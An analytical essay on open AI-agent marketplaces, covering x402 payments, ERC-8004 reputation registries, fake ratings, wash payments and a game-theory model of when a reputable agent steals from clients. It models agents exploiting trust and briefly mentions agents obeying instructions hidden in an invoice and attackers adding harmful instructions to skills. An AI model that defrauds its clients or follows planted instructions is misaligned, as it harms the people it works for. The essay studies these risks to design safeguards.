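x402 revives a dormant web status code, 402 "Payment Required". When an agent requests a paid service, the server replies with that code and a price. The agent signs a payment, a company called a facilitator submits it to the blockchain and covers the transaction fee, and the server delivers the service.

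*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of escrow for larger jobs. A client locks up the payment, a provider submits the work, and an evaluator named at the start, who can be the client, decides whether the provider gets the money. If nobody decides before the deadline, the client gets a refund, even if the provider has submitted the work.

### A lasting name without a known owner

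An ERC-8004 name can last as long as the blockchain, but nobody checks who owns it. The owner can sell the token, or abandon it after a fraud and register another. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* acknowledges that the registry can prove a description belongs to an agent, but not that the agent works or is harmless.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, service address, model or software version, what its wallet may spend, its permitted tasks and its record. Such an identity would show when an agent with a good record had changed hands or switched to a different model. Owners can currently choose whether to declare themselves. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain investigation company TRM Labs, reports that most don't and that nobody verifies the claims of those who do.

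### Registered agents and real use

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three networks up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as probably coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing the flagged reviewers' | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
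| Median cost of posting a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents, or 7%, declared a usable service. The others aren't necessarily fraudulent, since people can reserve a name before they have an agent.

Registrations have grown quickly since then. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a live counter from a commercial tracking service, showed 1.68 million registrations in late 2026, and 12% of them had a readable description. ASPERN may cover more networks, so the two totals don't give a precise growth rate. ASPERN also contacted 2,040 of the computers that supposedly host agents, and 270 answered.

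Payment counts are even more misleading. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, counted more than 138 million agent payments on Base. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments on the same network over 280 days to June 2026. They totaled $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each.

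Ling and colleagues traced the money and found that in 21% of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated within a closed group. Another 64% stayed within groups of linked wallets. Some of those groups may be legitimate platforms moving customers' money, but their payments aren't evidence of outside demand for the service. At most $20.3 million could have been independent trade, and only $188,000 demonstrably reached a service listed in the main x402 catalogue.

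Software other than AI agents can also use x402. Hodge started with $52.7 million of payments on three networks and removed self-payments, bulk transfers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that appeared to come from agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025. Hodge assumed that agents pay varying prices, so the estimate would miss an agent that buys the same service repeatedly. Even so, these markets still have very little trade to exploit.

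### Ratings for a quarter of a cent

The reputation registry stops an agent's owner from rating it from the owner's registered address, but the owner can still post a rating from another wallet. Xiong and colleagues found that 98.7–100% of ratings came with no evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had made any payment of the kind x402 uses.

The researchers looked for coordinated reviewers by identifying wallets that had received their first funds from the same source. This method can also flag unrelated people who use the same wallet provider. But in the largest groups, reviewers also moved systematically through long lists of agents and reused the same scores and labels, which looks much more like automation than independent opinion. ASPERN's later count is consistent with this, since ten addresses wrote 38% of the 818,000 ratings it had read.

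The registry's built-in score is a simple average, with almost no limit on how high or low a rating can be. An agent on one of the networks had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. Even if ratings had to be between 0 and 100, one extra perfect score would raise the median agent's average above 90. Submitting that score on Base would cost 0.27 cents, while the median agent had received 70 cents in payments.

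A buyer can't use such ratings to tell honest agents from dishonest ones, but these figures don't show that most agents are exploitative. Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether anyone lost money because of a false rating, and some of the activity may be meant to make new platforms look busy.

The researchers recommend replacing the average with a median, limiting the influence of reviewers who share a source of funds, and requiring proof of payment with each rating. Proof of payment has limited value because fraudsters can pay themselves cheaply. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million x402 payments would cost about $356,000 in transaction fees, or 0.26 cents each. A self-payment before each review would therefore roughly double the cost of a fake rating on Base, and the facilitator would cover the increase. Proof of payment would be stronger if a rating's weight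 depended on money that had left the group of linked wallets.

### Reputation as something to steal

Even accurate ratings may fail to keep an agent honest. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose reputation brings in business. More business makes honesty more valuable, because the agent has more future income to lose. But clients then entrust the agent with more money at any one time, so it can steal more. The Silk Road seller Tony76 exploited his reputation in this way.

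The model uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Value the agent handles in one period, which rises with its rating and the depth of its record | $10,000 at its peak |
| θ | Share of that value it can steal at once | 50% |
| f | Fee for honest work, as a share of the value handled | 5% |
| k | Cost of restarting after cheating | $500 |
| d | Deposit, as a share of the value handled | to be calculated |
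| a | Cost of tying up the deposit for one period, as a share of the deposit | 2% |
| c | Cost of the effort that honest work takes | ignored at first |

An agent that cheats earns (θ − d)v − k in that period, because it keeps what it steals but loses its deposit and has to restart. An honest agent earns (f − ad)v − c. Cheating therefore beats one period of honest work when

(θ − f − (1 − a)d) × v > k − c.

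Suppose there is no deposit and honest work takes no effort. At peak volume, cheating brings in $4,500 and honest work $500. An agent handling less than about $1,111 earns no more by cheating than by working honestly, because restarting costs too much compared with what it could steal.

Requiring a deposit that the agent loses if it cheats is called staking and slashing. The deposit that makes the two options equal is

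d = (θ − f − k/v) / (1 − a) = (0.50 − 0.05 − 0.05) / 0.98 ≈ 41%.

At peak volume, the deposit is $4,082. A cheat would steal $5,000, lose the deposit and pay $500 to restart, for a net gain of $418. An honest agent would net the same amount after earning $500 in fees and paying $82 for the tied-up capital.

The formula assumes that every cheat loses its deposit. If only half do, the deposit has to rise to 83% of the value handled, and if fewer than 42% do, it has to exceed the full value. The cost of doing the work well matters less, since a cost of $300 raises the deposit to only 44%.

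The assumed restart cost may also be too high. At 0.27 cents per rating, a history of 1,000 ratings on Base costs $2.70. If buyers believed that history, restarting would be almost free and the deposit would have to be about 46%.

### When future business is enough

The threshold doesn't account for anything after the current period. Suppose the agent values a dollar earned next period at 95 cents today. If its volume stayed the same, a 5% fee in every period would be worth as much as all the money it handles in one period. That is twice what it could steal, so it would stay honest without a deposit. If it valued next period's dollar at only 80 cents, the same fees would be worth a quarter of the money it handles in one period, and it would gain more by stealing half.

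Below 90 cents, a better reputation increases this agent's incentive to cheat, because the amount it can steal grows faster than the value of its future fees. This is most likely for agents that have few customers or whose owners plan to shut them down soon.

Gatta and colleagues also solved the model numerically. In their main example, an agent can steal 70% of what it handles and charges 6%. If the agent values next period's dollar at 90 cents and its reputation changes very slowly, their formula implies that it stays honest until it handles about 45% of its peak volume and then steals. With capital costs of 3%, a deposit of 30% of the value handled was enough to eliminate cheating at every level of reputation. The one-period formula, which includes only the immediate gain from stealing, would require a deposit of 61%, about twice as much.

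A larger deposit can increase the temptation to cheat. An honest agent pays for the tied-up capital in every period, while a cheat loses the deposit only once. The repeated cost can outweigh the single loss for an agent that cares a lot about the future and handles a lot of money. In the slow-changing version of the model, this never turned an honest agent into a cheat, but only because the model assumes that fees always exceed the cost of capital.

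Cheating is generally more attractive when an agent can keep its name and most of its reputation afterwards than when it has to start again from nothing. Under ERC-8004's average score, if an agent with 999 perfect ratings robs a client who then gives it a zero, its score drops only from 100 to 99.9. A confirmed theft should therefore cancel an agent's past ratings instead of counting as one bad review.

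Deposits can also make honest agents less careful. When Gatta and colleagues assumed that the agent never cheats, they found that its effort fell or stayed the same as the required deposit rose. The cost of capital makes extra business less profitable, so the agent gains less from good reviews that attract business. Effort also tended to fall as an agent's rating improved, but to rise as its record became better established. The researchers conclude that a market should require the smallest deposit that prevents cheating.

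The model assumes that there are no fake ratings and that feedback always matches service quality. Both assumptions are far from what Xiong and colleagues found, so the model's figures are better for comparing rules than for setting a deposit in a real registry.

### Deposits need money and a judge

An honest owner eventually gets the deposit back, but has to raise the money first. In the worked example, a company whose capital costs 2% per period keeps $418 of its $500 fee. For a small developer whose capital costs 10% per period, the same formula requires a deposit of $4,444, which costs $444 to fund and leaves $56 of the fee. If capital costs more than about 11%, honest work loses money. Shorter jobs reduce the funding cost because the market can return the deposit sooner.

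Market operators could also set deposits according to the amount at risk. In the example, an agent handling $2,000 needs a deposit of only about 20%, and one handling $1,000 needs none. A flat rate of 41% would burden small traders for no benefit. But one owner could split a large business among many small agents to qualify for lower rates, so these rates work only if each new identity is expensive or operators can identify which agents share an owner.

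A deposit system also needs a judge to decide when an agent has cheated. If the judge wrongly confiscates the deposit in 1% of periods, an honest agent at peak volume loses an average of $41 per period, a tenth of its profit. Judging is easy when software can check the result, as with a calculation that anyone can repeat. It's much harder to judge a legal summary or a design, and an honest agent that runs a language model twice can get two different answers.

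ERC-8183 gives the evaluator complete power over the payment. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject work arbitrarily, and the standard includes no way to appeal. A dishonest client who acts as evaluator can receive the work, reject it and get the money back. A dishonest provider benefits if the evaluator is its accomplice. The parties can choose an independent evaluator, but then both have to trust it.

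In a forum discussion of *ERC-8183*, one participant suggests that evaluators should post deposits too. A semi-random draw, weighted by deposit size, would assign them to jobs so that a client couldn't pick a friend. The deposit would have to exceed what an evaluator could gain from corruption. This would make bribery more expensive, but somebody would still have to decide whether the evaluator was wrong, and the wealthiest evaluators would judge the most cases.

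### Tying agents to legal persons

A registry could instead require a person or company to take legal responsibility for each agent. Victims would have someone to sue, and a ban could apply to all of an owner's agents at once. The requirement would also make restarting more expensive. In the worked example, no deposit is needed if cheating costs the owner at least $4,500 in lost standing, legal penalties or both. A shell company that costs $200 to register would provide little of that protection. Legal responsibility wouldn't stop a reputable company's agent from learning to cheat or an attacker from hijacking it, but it would give the company a strong reason to look for both problems.

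Linking agents to their owners could seriously reduce privacy, because public blockchains keep a permanent record of every payment. If each agent's owner were public, competitors could see which data a company was buying and from whom. A trusted organisation could check owners privately and issue certified pseudonyms, as Friedman and Resnick proposed. But it would need to be able to identify an owner after a fraud, so it would hold sensitive records and have the power to expose people.

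Identity checks also exclude people who lack accepted documents or live in countries that the checker doesn't serve. ERC-8183 is more flexible because the client can attach an identity check or a list of approved providers to a particular job. A client could require a legal name for a $10,000 contract and accept anonymous agents for a 10-cent one.

### Certifying the agent

Certification means an independent body tests an agent and vouches for how it behaves. This suits newcomers with good software but no track record. The tests could also check things that can't be learned from an owner's name, such as whether the agent obeys instructions hidden in an invoice.

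A certificate applies only to the version of an agent that the certifier tested. The skills.sh attackers could have passed a test on the first day because they added the harmful instructions later. A certificate would therefore have to name the exact model, instructions and tools, and lapse when any of them changed. Frequent retesting costs a large company little per customer, but a hobbyist might have to stop updating an agent or give up the certificate. Certifiers also have a conflict of interest if the developers they test pay them.

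### Control by model and payment companies

The companies that supply language models or process payments may be able to remove exploiters more effectively than any registry. A model company can close the account of someone who uses its model for fraud, which affects all of that person's agents in every market. A payment company can refuse to process payments to exploiters, as banks did with shops that advertised through spam.

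Agent payments already depend on a few companies, even though anyone can use the blockchain. Hodge found that 99.6% of the value paid through x402 was in USDC, a digital currency whose issuer can freeze the coins held at a particular address. On both networks that Ling and colleagues studied, one facilitator dominated. Established payment companies are also helping to shape the standard. Block joined the x402 Foundation in September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Block Joins Push to Standardize Agentic Payments* (2026).

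Such companies could stop frauds that can't be detected from within a single market, but their mistakes would be just as far-reaching. An honest developer who lost access to the main currency might lose every customer at once. A model company that also sells its own agents could find reasons to exclude competitors. To detect fraud, it would have to monitor what customers' agents do, including confidential work.

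Controls on models are also limited because anyone can download a capable model and run it without a supplier's permission. Fraudsters could switch to these models, while honest users of commercial models would still be under surveillance. Payment controls are harder to avoid as long as sellers want USDC, but they don't stop exploiters that steal passwords or data, as in phishing.

Of these options, checking owners' legal identity for larger jobs seems the most promising, provided that owners can choose among several organisations to do the check. This makes cheating less worthwhile without giving any one company control of the market. Payment companies are better suited to acting on established fraud than to deciding in advance who may trade.

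### Agents outside the gates

A market that requires every owner to prove a legal identity is no longer open in the sense of admitting agents with little or no vetting. It could remain partly open by letting anyone make small trades and requiring proof of identity or a deposit only for larger ones. Under the ERC-8004 standard, security is meant to increase with the value at risk, from ordering a pizza to getting a medical diagnosis.

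The limit for unchecked agents would have to be very low. With the figures from the worked example, an agent that can replace its reputation for $2.70 gains by cheating once it handles more than $6. A $6 limit would still allow most of today's x402 trade, since the average payment on Base is 32 cents, but it would rule out most work that people pay other people to do.

Stricter entry checks would also make conditions worse for the agents left outside. Suppose a market has 900 honest agents and 100 exploiters, and a new identity check admits 80% of the honest agents and 10% of the exploiters. Exploiters would make up 1.4% of the agents inside, but 33% of those outside. The 180 honest agents that failed the check would look much more suspicious than before, although their behaviour hadn't changed.

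Some of those agents would find a sponsor. Xiong and colleagues identified an account linked to a platform called Nookplot that had registered 6,975 agents and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses. A similar platform could check small developers itself and take responsibility for their agents. It would probably charge for the risk, and it could stop sponsoring them at any time. Exploiters would also look for sponsors, or rent the names of agents already admitted, as Amazon sellers rented the accounts of real reviewers.
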